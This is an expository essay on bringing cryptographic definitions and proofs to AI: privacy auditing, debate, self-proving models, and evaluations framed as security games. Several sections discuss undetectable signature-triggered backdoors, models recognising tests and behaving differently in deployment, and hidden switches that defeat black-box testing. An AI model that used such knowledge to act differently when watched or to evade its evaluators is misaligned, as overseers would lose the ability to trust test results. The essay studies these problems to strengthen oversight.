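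Privacy does reduce performance, as VaultGemma's scores show, but the size of the reduction depends on the task and the exact definition of privacy. *On the Price of Privacy for Language Identification and Generation* (2026) analyses two idealized tasks, identifying a language from examples and generating new sentences in it. If the definition allows a small δ that does not shrink too quickly, the error falls as fast with more data as it would without privacy. With δ = 0, the error in generation can fall much more slowly. These are long-run rates, so they don't predict a particular model's scores.

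Villa and colleagues object, with more justification, that the definition treats every record as equally confidential. A trainer who could identify the sensitive records would need to protect only those. But a program that identifies them can make mistakes, and differential privacy avoids such mistakes by protecting every record.

### Attacking a private model to test the proof

Auditors can also use the coin-tossing game to test a claimed ε. Steinke and colleagues toss a coin for each of a set of extra records, known as canaries, to decide whether to include it in the training data. After training, the auditor guesses which canaries the trainer used, for example from how well the model predicts them.

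If there are 1,000 canaries and the developer claims ε = 1, the auditor should guess at most about 731 correctly on average. Allowing for luck, 770 or more correct guesses would refute the claim with 95 percent confidence. Earlier audits had to train hundreds of models, but this one needs only a single training run because the coin tosses are independent. On an image classifier with a proved ε of at most 4, Steinke and colleagues showed that the true value was at least 1.8.

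An audit can also expose a false theorem or a programming error. In *Debugging Differential Privacy*, Tramèr, Terzis and colleagues (2022) audited a method whose designers had published its code and claimed an ε of 0.21. They trained 100,000 models on a standard set of handwritten digits and another 100,000 on the same set plus one mislabelled image. Their test for the extra image was positive for 4,922 of the models trained with it and 174 of those trained without it. Even after a generous allowance for chance, the ratio was about 16 to 1, which requires an ε above 2.79. The code divided by the batch size one time too many, so it added far too little noise.

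Such mistakes are common. In *Privacy in Theory, Bugs in Practice*, Cebere, Erb and colleagues (2026) checked 12 open-source libraries and found 13 violations. Their tool runs a program on two datasets that differ in one record, using the same random outputs both times. If a part of the program that should not depend on the data behaves differently, the tool has found a leak. It also measures how much the record changes each intermediate result and compares this with the figure the programmer used to set the noise. These checks locate the faulty step, which an attack on the finished model cannot do.

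An audit that fails to find a leak is harder to interpret. For image models with a proved ε of 8, *Optimizing Canaries for Privacy Auditing with Metagradient Descent* (2025) reports measured values of about 0.4, even with canaries designed to be easy to detect. An ε of 0.4 corresponds to a success rate of 60 percent for the auditor, while an ε of 8 would allow 99.97 percent. Either the proved limit is far above what these models leak, or the auditors have not found the best attack. Someone who relies on the lower number is trusting a system because known attacks failed, as people trusted the knapsack scheme.

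Most large models have no privacy theorem. In *Privacy Auditing with Zero (0) Training Run*, Cebere, Bleistein and colleagues (2026) say this is because private training lowers quality and requires a costly rebuild of training systems. An audit can still show that these models leak training data, but there is no proven upper limit on the leakage to compare the result with. In *Advancing the State-of-the-Art in Empirical Privacy Auditing*, Mitchell, Andrew and colleagues (2026) make canaries by having a language model write unusually random text, then fine-tune a model on a company's emails with the canaries mixed in. They also audit text that the fine-tuned model generates, by training a second model on it and testing that model for traces of the canaries.

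Outsiders cannot plant canaries in a model that a company has already trained. They can compare texts known to be in the training data with texts known not to be, but the two groups may differ in other ways. If the first group is books from before 2020 and the second is books from after 2023, an auditor could separate them by vocabulary without using the model. The zero-run method estimates how well someone could separate the groups this way and corrects for it. The correction depends on the accuracy of that estimate, whereas an audit with planted canaries relies only on the fairness of the coin flips that decide which canaries to include.

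### Debate

An interactive proof lets someone check an answer they couldn't have found themselves. In 2018, Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei proposed doing this with two AI systems that argue for opposite answers. A human judge, who may know much less than either system, decides which one won.

Suppose a judge has time to look up only one number in a list of 1,024, and a debater states the total of the list. The debater must also state the total of each half. If the overall total is wrong, at least one of the half totals is wrong too, and the opponent picks that half. The debater then splits it in the same way. After ten rounds a single number is left, and the judge looks it up. A competent opponent always defeats a false claim, and a debater who tells the truth never loses.

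For soundness, the judge of a debate relies on the opponent to find mistakes, whereas the verifier in the interactive proofs of 1985 had to trust only its own random coin flips. A false claim can therefore win a debate if both debaters miss the mistake or if the opponent does not try to expose it.

The first theorems assumed debaters with unlimited computing power. According to *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* (2026), Beth Barnes pointed out in 2020 that the protocols fail if the debaters are equally powerful but limited. This is known as the problem of obfuscated arguments, and factoring provides an example. Suppose a dishonest debater claims that a 600-digit number has no factors, and splits this into the claims that it has none in the lower half of the possible range and none in the upper half. The debater can do this without knowing where the mistake is. The opponent can quickly show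 that the number is composite, because the tests for this don't need to find factors. But to say which half of the argument is wrong, the opponent has to know which half of the range contains a factor, and working that out about a thousand times, halving the range each time, would factor the number.

In 2023, Irving, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras proposed a partial solution called doubly-efficient debate. The honest debater needs only a reasonable amount of computation, but the protocol works for a more limited class of problems. It suits questions like what a list of numbers adds up to, where an honest debater can do the whole calculation and the judge checks one disputed step.

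The same three extended this in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). One system, the prover, breaks a claim into smaller ones. The other, the estimator, gives the probability that each is true, without having to find the false one. The prover can then challenge an estimate as too high or too low. In the factoring example, if the prover splits the range into 1,000 parts, the estimator can give each a 99.9 percent chance of containing no factor. The prover can't gain from a challenge unless it knows which part contains a factor.

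The theorem requires the honest prover's argument to be stable, meaning that small errors in the estimates don't change its conclusion. An argument with 1,000 steps that must all be true is not stable. If the estimator lowers the probability of each step from 100 to 99.9 percent, the chance that all of them hold falls to about 37 percent. The same change would hardly affect an argument based on the majority of 1,000 independent observations. The protocol therefore protects the judge from long chains of doubtful steps, but an honest prover whose only argument is such a chain may be unable to win.

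In most experiments so far, language models have played both the debaters and the judge. Brown-Cohen and colleagues say these experiments show "some positive signs" that debate makes judgements more accurate on standard question sets. The theorems don't cover these experiments, because the theorems assume that the judge decides the last small question correctly, and a language model may not. People might also disagree about what the correct decision is when the question is whether a plan is harmful.

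### Models that prove their answers

A model that is right 99 percent of the time on a medical test may still be wrong about a particular patient. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan (2026) use this example in the slides for their MIT course *Cryptography and Machine Learning* to introduce self-proving models, which Goldwasser had developed with Noga Amit, Orr Paradise and Guy Rothblum. A self-proving model gives an answer and then tries to prove to a fixed verification program that the answer is correct.

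The soundness condition is the one from 1985, and it covers every input. Completeness is weaker because a trained model can't be guaranteed to always succeed, so the model only has to convince the verifier on most inputs drawn from a given distribution. Soundness depends only on the verifier, which won't accept wrong answers however badly the model was trained, although a badly trained model will fail to prove many of its answers.

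The greatest common divisor of two numbers is a good example. Suppose the model answers 31 for 527 and 341, and offers the numbers 2 and −3 as proof. The verifier checks that 31 divides both numbers and that

2 × 527 − 3 × 341 = 31.

Any number that divides both 527 and 341 must also divide the left side, and therefore 31, so no common divisor can be larger than 31. A false answer would fail at least one of these checks.

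Developers can train such a model on recorded conversations that the verifier accepted, or reward it whenever the verifier accepts its attempts. The second method resembles reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now use widely. Goldwasser and Vaikuntanathan list versions for medical multiple-choice questions, computer vision and robots, but the guarantee does not automatically carry over to these. An answer key can serve as the verifier during training, but there is no key for a new patient. One of the listed methods has the language model judge its own answers instead of using a verifier, which removes the only part that soundness depended on.

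### What cryptographers can offer

In his 2025 lecture *Cryptography and AI*, Vaikuntanathan argued that cryptographers can contribute definitions, proofs by reduction, and the habit of asking what an adversary wants and can do. He also warned that they may have to think differently. In his description, cryptography puts theory first, assumes an adversary and demands as much as possible, while machine learning is empirical, optimistic and pragmatic.

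One of Vaikuntanathan's examples concerns programs that give similar images similar codes, such as Apple's NeuralHash, which compares photos on a phone with a database. An attacker might slightly alter an image in the database so that its code no longer matches, or make a harmless image whose code does match. Under his definition, the codes are robust if no efficient adversary, even one who knows the key, can find two inputs whose codes are much closer together or further apart than the inputs are.

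One way to compute a code is to multiply the input by a random matrix. With the single row (2.3, −1.7), the inputs (0, 0) and (1.7, 2.3) both give 0, so collisions are easy to find. This method of finding them fails if the input coordinates can only be −1, 0 or 1. Vaikuntanathan and colleagues proved that, with such a restriction and enough rows, the codes are robust if a certain problem about random matrices is hard. They had to propose this as a new assumption because the standard ones, including those about lattices, were not enough, and Vaikuntanathan invited his audience to break it. The theorem covers distances between lists of numbers, but a trained model still has to turn images into those lists, and nobody has proved anything about that step.

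Cryptography can also show that some kinds of testing cannot find a backdoor. A dishonest trainer can build a signature check into a model, so that it gives whatever answer the trainer wants when the input contains a valid signature and behaves normally otherwise. A tester who can only send inputs would have to forge a signature to find this backdoor, which no efficient tester can do if the signature scheme meets the 1984 definition of security.

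It may still be possible to remove a backdoor without finding it. If the correct answers follow a simple formula such as f(x) = 3x, we can compute f(5) by picking a random number such as 100, asking the model for f(105) and f(100), and subtracting the second answer from the first, which gives 315 − 300 = 15. The attacker does not control either input, so a trigger hidden in the original input has no effect. Goldwasser, Vaikuntanathan and two colleagues proved that versions of this method work for answers that are close to linear functions or polynomials. Neural networks are rarely needed for functions that simple, and it is unclear how much of the method would work for language.

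Vaikuntanathan also described several ways to get harmful requests past the filters around a language model, then said that "we still do not have definition(s) of alignment". He and Goldwasser explain in their course that a definition would have to express "doing what humans want" in a form that still holds when a capable system optimizes for it.

The adaptations with strong guarantees avoid this difficulty because their goals can be stated exactly and checked. Differential privacy limits a ratio of probabilities, and a self-proving model has to satisfy a particular program. Their designers also built the mechanism and the proof together. A private trainer limits each example's influence and adds noise because the theorem needs both, and the verifier for common divisors requires two extra numbers because they rule out a wrong answer. Debate's mechanism was also designed with its proof, but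 its goal can be checked only when the judge can settle the last question. Developers of ordinary language models train the system first and look for assurances afterwards, so an evaluator usually has neither a theorem to test nor a mechanism that would make one true.

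## Writing an AI evaluation as a security game

An evaluation is a test that helps someone decide what to do with a model, such as whether to release it. Evaluators mostly give inputs to the finished model and judge its replies, so a pass shows only how the model did on those inputs. Some researchers want evaluations to show more, and propose using the method cryptographers developed in the 1980s, which would mean defining what a test should establish and bounding the chance that its result is misleading.

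### The call for a soundness theorem

Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, has called for a science of evaluations. Two blog posts from 2026, both by the same writer, take up the call and compare the field with early cryptography. *Four Observations on AI Evaluations from BlueDot Unit 3* puts AI evaluation "roughly where cryptography was in the early 1980s", with plenty of techniques but no shared definition of soundness. Each company and benchmark has its own idea of what it measures, and the safety frameworks that rely on these tests inherit the gaps. The writer wants a theorem of the form

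Pr(adversary fools the eval) ≤ ε

under stated conditions. Once one test had such a theorem, designers of other tests would have to match it or explain why they couldn't. Regulators could also force the change by demanding formal specifications, which the writer thinks is more likely in the near term.

The second post, *To Be or to Game*, deals with models that notice a test and behave differently. It proposes a more ambitious target,

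Pr(harm | constraints) ≤ negl(n),

where negl(n) is a negligible function and n grows with the resources that developers put into monitoring and constraining the model. The writer admits that this is "not yet rigorous", and that a bound for one model and one use might say nothing about others.

The comparison describes evaluation today fairly, but it oversimplifies the history. The posts describe cryptography as formal since about 1985, but most practitioners ignored its definitions until the 1990s, and some schemes with proofs failed anyway. Writing down the inequality is also easier than deciding who the adversary is, what counts as fooling the test, and which random choices the probability covers.

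Murty, Paradise and Sharma (2023) had already tried to specify part of this in *Pseudointelligence*, following the definition of pseudorandomness. They describe a capability, such as translation, as an ideal source of acceptable answers. An evaluator questions either the model or the ideal source, then accepts or rejects. The model passes if the evaluator's acceptance rates for the two differ by at most ε. A claim that a model can translate is therefore incomplete without a specified evaluator, just as "looks random" was incomplete without a specified class of tests.

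Murty and colleagues' definition lets the evaluator learn from examples, as the model does, and they argue that anyone who puts more resources into the model should put more into the evaluator too. They also object to letting a trained model grade its own answers. A model that has learned that 7 × 8 is 54 will accept 54. An evaluator trained on separate examples could catch the mistake. Murty and colleagues leave provable bounds to later work, and their definition doesn't address whether a model's answers are responsible.

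### A game for AI agents

Villa and colleagues, who argued that private training conflicts with usefulness, also wrote a security game for AI systems. Following Rogaway's advice to define the object first, they define an AI system as any system with a learning phase and an inference phase. The learning phase turns data into a model over one or more rounds, and the inference phase turns a prompt and a context into a result. The context might include a developer's instructions or an email the system has fetched. The definition covers chatbots, classifiers and agents, whose results include code for a computer to run.

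The goal is a rule, φ, that assigns yes or no to every combination of prompt, context and result, where yes means the result is helpful and harmless. An efficient algorithm with access to the data sources but not to the model picks the prompt and context. A system is p-complete if, for every such algorithm, φ assigns yes with probability at least p when nobody interferes with the system.

The security game adds an adversary, with a list of permissions that says which of these steps it may influence:

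1. The system learns in rounds. With permission, the adversary sees the model after a round or replaces the training data.
2. With permission, the adversary examines the finished model or sends it queries.
3. The adversary chooses a prompt and, with permission, the context.
4. The system produces a result, and the adversary wins if φ says no.

A further rule cancels trivial wins. An adversary that has trained the model to believe that elephants can fly does not win by asking it whether elephants can fly. The adversary's advantage is

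Pr[adversary wins] − (1 − p),

so if a system is 0.95-complete and an adversary makes it fail 30 percent of the time, the advantage is 0.25.

These definitions need the kind of checking that caught mistakes in early cryptographic definitions. Completeness must hold for every efficient way of choosing prompts, including an algorithm that always picks the same trick question. If a model answers 99 percent of ordinary questions well but reliably fails on one known trick question, p is close to 0. The adversary's advantage then can't rise much above 0, so the system counts as secure because it fails so easily. Drawing the prompts for completeness from a stated distribution, as the definition of self-proving models does, would avoid this problem.

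Villa and colleagues also prove a composition theorem, which lets designers treat parts of a system separately. A "creative" system proposes a result and a "boring" one accepts or blocks it. If the filter is p₁-complete and the creative system is p₂-complete, the combination is p-complete with

p ≥ p₁ + p₂ − 1.

The proof adds the parts' failure rates. If a filter succeeds at least 99 percent of the time and a creative system at least 98 percent, the combination fails at most 1 + 2 = 3 percent of the time. For security, a reduction turns an attack on the combination into attacks on the two parts, simulating the other part in each case. The guarantee weakens as parts are added, so ten parts at 99 percent guarantee only 90 percent together. With two parts at 50 percent, the guaranteed success rate is zero.

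The theorem also depends on how φ treats a blank answer. If the creative system writes something useful but harmful and the filter correctly blocks it, neither part has failed, but the user gets a blank answer. The bound holds only if φ accepts the blank in this case. But if φ accepted every blank, a system that never answered would count as perfect.

The weakest point is φ. Villa and colleagues concede that no algorithm can define correctness or usefulness for a general-purpose system. Their example is an assistant that, asked about a user's next meeting, replies that it is the one after the current meeting, which is correct but useless. People also disagree about what is harmful, so φ depends on whether a developer, a user or a regulator writes it.

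In the signature game, anyone can run the verification algorithm to check whether a forgery is valid. φ may also determine a winner, but no program can compute which side won. An evaluator has to use human graders or another model instead, and any measured result then describes the game as those graders judge it. The composition theorem doesn't remove this difficulty, because a filter with p₁ close to 1 would already have to decide most of what φ decides.

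### From test results to deployment

A narrower goal makes a proof possible. As an illustration, not a published result, suppose a developer has given a chatbot a password that it must never reveal, and wants to know how often the chatbot will reveal it in use. A program can easily check for failures by searching each reply for the password.

An evaluator draws 3,000 prompts at random from a large set of test prompts and sees no failures. If the chatbot failed on 0.1 percent of the set, the chance of 3,000 passes in a row would be 0.999³⁰⁰⁰, or about 5 percent. The evaluator can therefore say with 95 percent confidence that the chatbot's failure rate on that set is below about 0.1 percent.

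Users will send different prompts. As *When Evaluation Becomes a Side Channel* (2026) explains, applying test results to deployment assumes that a model behaves similarly in both settings, and the same test record could come from models that behave very differently outside the test. We can replace this assumption with a number by using one of Yao's distinguishers. If no efficient algorithm can tell test prompts from deployment prompts with advantage above d, then

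deployment failure rate ≤ test failure rate + d.

To prove this, we build a distinguisher out of the chatbot and the failure checker:

1. It receives a prompt, which comes from either the test set or deployment.
2. It runs the chatbot on the prompt.
3. It searches the reply for the password and outputs 1 if it finds it.

On both deployment prompts and test prompts, it outputs 1 as often as the chatbot fails. Its advantage is therefore the difference between the two failure rates, which by assumption is at most d. With d = 0.02, the evaluator could promise a deployment failure rate below about 2.1 percent.

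This is a small reduction. We can use a model that behaves well only in tests to recognize tests, whether it behaves differently because it has noticed the test or because users' prompts are harder. But the distinguisher has to run the checker, so failure must be efficiently checkable. The proof does not work for φ. If human graders judge the replies, d has to hold for distinguishers that include human graders.

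The proof also covers only single prompts. An agent's later inputs depend on what it did earlier, so for agents the assumption would have to cover distinguishers that interact with the whole test environment. Even for single prompts, a failure rate of 0.1 percent allows 1,000 failures in a million conversations. The bound is an average over ordinary users, so it doesn't apply to someone who searches for a prompt that extracts the password, which is the case the security game models.

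*Alignment Verifiability in Large Language Models* (2026) proves a related bound, which limits how much a model's behaviour can differ between testing and deployment by how much information the context provides about which of the two it is in. By a standard inequality, even a hundredth of a bit allows the rate of some behaviour to differ by about 12 percentage points. The bound holds for observers with unlimited computing power, whereas d only has to cover efficient ones.

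### How well models recognize tests

Nobody can measure d directly, because it covers algorithms that haven't been written yet. But any algorithm that recognizes tests gives a lower limit on d, and language models are good at recognizing them. *EvalDetectBench* (Li, Ochwang'i and colleagues, 2026) showed 12 models 413 transcripts of evaluations and 333 of real use. It asked each model up to five questions about every transcript, such as whether its purpose was to get something done or to assess the model. Each transcript's score was the share of answers that were "evaluation".

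They report the results as an AUC, the probability that a random evaluation gets a higher score than a random transcript of real use, counting ties as half. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect recognition gives 1. To convert an AUC to an advantage, we can use the scores as a distinguisher that outputs 1 above some cutoff. If no cutoff had an advantage above d, the AUC could be at most 1 − (1 − d)²/2. Therefore

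d ≥ 1 − √(2(1 − AUC)).

| Model | AUC | d is at least |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.76 | 0.31 |
| GPT-5.4 | 0.83 | 0.42 |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 0.87 | 0.49 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.89 | 0.53 |

At an AUC of 0.83, the evaluator who saw no failures in 3,000 prompts can promise only that the chatbot will fail less than about 42 percent of the time in deployment, which is too weak to be useful. The bound seems to be getting worse, because the newest model that Li and colleagues tested from each of Anthropic, OpenAI and Google had the highest AUC of that company's models. An earlier study by Joe Needham and colleagues found AUCs of up to 0.83 overall and 0.95 for agents. An AUC of 0.95 means that d is at least 0.68.

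When d is large, the evaluator can no longer use the argument that ruled out a difference between the model's behavior in tests and its behavior elsewhere. This does not show that the model misbehaves when nobody is testing it, since it may recognize every test and act the same way regardless.

The figures also depend on how Li and colleagues collected the transcripts. They took the examples of real use from public sources, which may not match any company's traffic. The judge sees the replies as well as the prompts, and some models' replies look more natural than others'. In one experiment, which model wrote the replies accounted for 11 percent of the variation in scores. Some of the AUC may therefore reflect writing style, whereas the distinguisher in our proof starts from the prompt alone. On the other hand, a judge might hide its ability by answering dishonestly, and nobody has tested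 for this.

Li and colleagues treat their result as an upper limit on how well a model detects tests without being asked. The same result is a lower limit on d, because d depends on the best efficient algorithm, which does at least as well as any one model.

Some developers use an easier measure and count how often a model says it is being tested. *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) found that the Beam model did this at similar rates in safety tests and ordinary use, except in tests of whether users could talk it out of its safety rules. But a model can recognize a test without mentioning it. *Evaluation Awareness in Language Models* (2026) found that, in six models, a simple classifier could separate test prompts from deployment prompts using the models' internal activity. In more than 93.9 percent of samples, the models' replies showed no sign of this distinction. Searching replies for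 remarks about being tested is only one weak distinguisher, so a low count doesn't imply a low d.

### Tests made from real conversations

Evaluators can also try to make d smaller. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) did this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real conversations with an earlier model, cut each one off after a user's message and had the new model write the next reply.

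When asked to classify transcripts as evaluations or real use, GPT-5.2 labelled at least 98.9 percent of the transcripts from every kind of traditional test as evaluations, but only 5.38 percent of real conversations, an advantage of at least 0.93. The format often revealed the tests, for example when a prompt read like an exam question or asked for a file called solution.py. GPT-5.2 labelled simulated conversations as evaluations at a rate within a factor of 2.6 of the rate for real ones, or at most about 14 percent, so this detector's advantage on them was at most about 0.09.

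Agents are harder to simulate because they use tools, and an unreleased model should not touch live systems. Williams and colleagues had another model imitate the tools' responses. They then gave a discriminator a real and a simulated continuation of the same session, and its task was to pick the real one. At first it chose the simulated one 11.6 percent of the time. This rose to 49.5 percent, almost the same as guessing, when the simulator also had the original session, the code as it stood at the time, records of past tool calls and read-only network access.

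Other papers describe similar contests. In *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026), a judge compares each test with one of 30 real sessions. Ten of those sessions contain misbehaviour, so that misbehaviour alone doesn't reveal the test. *Improving Evaluation Realism with Inference-Time Compute and Deployment Scaffolds* (2026) describes a version in which the tested model is itself the judge, which also catches cases where the model recognises a test but would not have mentioned it.

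A score near 50 percent means that one discriminator failed. OpenAI's team had spent eight rounds improving the simulator and the discriminator against each other, which makes the result more convincing than a fixed test would. But programmers once trusted random number generators for similar reasons, and better tests later exposed flaws in generators that had passed all the earlier ones.

Even a very small d allows large relative errors about rare failures. Williams and colleagues predicted that in 1.7 of every 100,000 replies, GPT-5.4 would use its browser as a calculator while acting as if it had searched the web. The real figure was 35.2, about 21 times as many. The difference is only 0.03 percentage points, so the bound would have permitted it even with d = 0.001. A limit on the ratio of the two rates, like the one in differential privacy, would suit rare failures better, but a set of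 test prompts does not enforce one.

The OpenAI team's other forecasts were more accurate. For misbehaviours whose rate changed by at least half, the simulation predicted the direction of the change 84 percent of the time. The team also stated one result in a form that a cryptographer would recognize, an upper bound with explicit assumptions. After GPT-5.4's release, they searched about 700,000 samples of real use for new kinds of misbehaviour and found none. They concluded with 95 percent confidence that no new kind occurred more than about 2.9 times in 100,000. The bound assumes that there were at most ten new kinds and that the audit caught any kind that appeared ten times or more.

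### What black-box testing cannot establish

In black-box testing, the evaluator sees only a model's inputs and outputs. Srivastava (2026), in *Fundamental Limits of Black-Box Safety Evaluation*, proves limits on this for a model with a hidden switch. While the switch is off, the model's replies are exactly those of a safe model. The switch is on for a fraction a of test inputs and a larger fraction b of deployment inputs. Write L for the difference in average harm between the two positions, on a scale from 0 to 1. An evaluator draws m random test inputs and estimates the harm in deployment. Whatever method the evaluator uses, for either the safe model or the one with the switch, the expected error is at least

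(bL/4)(1 − a)ᵐ.

Suppose the switch is on for one test input in 100,000 and one deployment input in ten, and L is 1. After 3,000 tests, the error is at least 2.4 percentage points. When ma is at most 1/6, as it is here, Srivastava simplifies this lower bound to 5bL/24, or 2.1 points. By the same arithmetic as in the password example, a 95 percent chance of seeing the switch on at least once takes about 300,000 tests. If the switch were on for one test input in 1,000, it would take 2,996.

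This agrees with the bound for the chatbot. The switch distinguishes deployment inputs from test inputs with an advantage of b − a, or about 0.1. So d is at least 0.1, and the evaluator could not have promised a failure rate below 10 percent.

Srivastava proves that even if an evaluator chooses each input after seeing the earlier replies, the error can still be at least 7aL/32 when ma is at most 1/8. This limit is much less worrying because it depends on a, not b. With a at one in 100,000, it is about two in a million, which matters only if failures are catastrophic or the number of uses is enormous. Under standard cryptographic assumptions, however, hidden behaviour can be provably undetectable by any efficient evaluator who sees only inputs and outputs.

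These are worst-case results, and Srivastava notes that they don't imply that ordinary trained models contain such switches. But a switch can also arise without deception. For example, engineers may test a self-driving car mostly on dry roads, while its owner drives in snow every day.

Srivastava also offers a way around the limits for evaluators who have a probe, a program that reads the model's internal activity and guesses whether the switch is on. However, the proof corrects for the probe's errors incorrectly. Suppose the switch is on for 10 percent of deployment inputs, the model fails exactly when it is on, and the probe is right 90 percent of the time whether the switch is on or off. The true failure rate is 10 percent, but the formula gives about 1.2 percent even with unlimited data. This mistake doesn't affect the limits on black-box testing, which have separate proofs. The method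 also requires samples of deployment inputs, and an evaluator who has those and can recognize a failure could just count failures.

### Where the comparison breaks down

Researchers have not agreed on what a safe model has to do. Supporters of the analogy can point out that "hides all partial information" also seemed vague until 1982, when Goldwasser and Micali made it exact by comparing an eavesdropper who sees the ciphertext with one who doesn't. Helpfulness and harmlessness have no comparable baseline, and nobody has found a way to define them without deciding which results are good. Evaluators can still write exact definitions for narrow failures, such as revealing a password, but they then have to convince people that these failures are the ones that matter. A definition written for single replies also may not carry over to agents.

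AI evaluations also have no known source of hardness. Anyone who forges a provably secure signature has solved a problem like factoring, but a model can fool a test without solving any such problem. The bound for the chatbot relies on tests being hard to recognize, but models already recognize most of them, and developers keep making models more capable.

*To Be or to Game* suggests relying on incentives instead. Bitcoin pays its participants for honest work, and developers could train a model by rewarding behaviour that evaluators can verify. But someone would still have to test whether the training had worked.

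A better reply is that some guarantees don't depend on any problem being hard to compute. In the interactive proofs of 1985, soundness came from the verifier's coin tosses. Once the model has replied, an evaluator can likewise toss coins to decide which real conversations to audit. The audited conversations then come from exactly the same distribution as the rest, so d is 0 against any algorithm. But the failures an audit finds have already affected real users. Random audits are therefore useful for common, minor failures and for deciding whether to withdraw a model, but they cannot show in advance that a release is safe.

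Another problem with the proposed bound negl(n) is that nobody has identified a suitable n. In cryptography, a longer key adds far more work for an attacker than for the user. With testing, an evaluator who wants to lower the limit on the failure rate from one in 1,000 to one in a million has to run 1,000 times as many tests, and no number of tests reduces d. Spending more on monitoring may well reduce harm, but there is no evidence that the harm shrinks faster than one over every polynomial.

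Evaluators can do without a negligible bound, as Bellare and Rogaway did when they gave explicit numbers for fixed key lengths. A 2 percent bound, stated with its conditions, would be useful even if nobody could make it negligible.

The hardest difference to overcome is that developers produce models by training. Cryptographers could change a scheme until a proof worked, but evaluators receive a model whose billions of parameters were adjusted in training until it scored well, with no known reason why it must behave in a particular way on a new input. Evaluators do have one advantage, because they need to rule out bad behaviour by only one model, which its developer can inspect, while cryptographers must rule out every efficient adversary. Worst-case limits like Srivastava's may not apply to that one model. To benefit from this, evaluators need an assumption about the model that others can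 check independently. Assuming that it behaves the same way in tests and in deployment would be like assuming that a new cipher is secure.

Developers can also put the part that needs a proof outside the trained model, as when a filter checks the output of a creative system. If the filter only has to decide something exact, such as whether an agent's code sends files outside the company, its designers can build it for that purpose and prove that it works. The proof would hold whatever code the model proposed, but it would not cover the quality of the agent's work.
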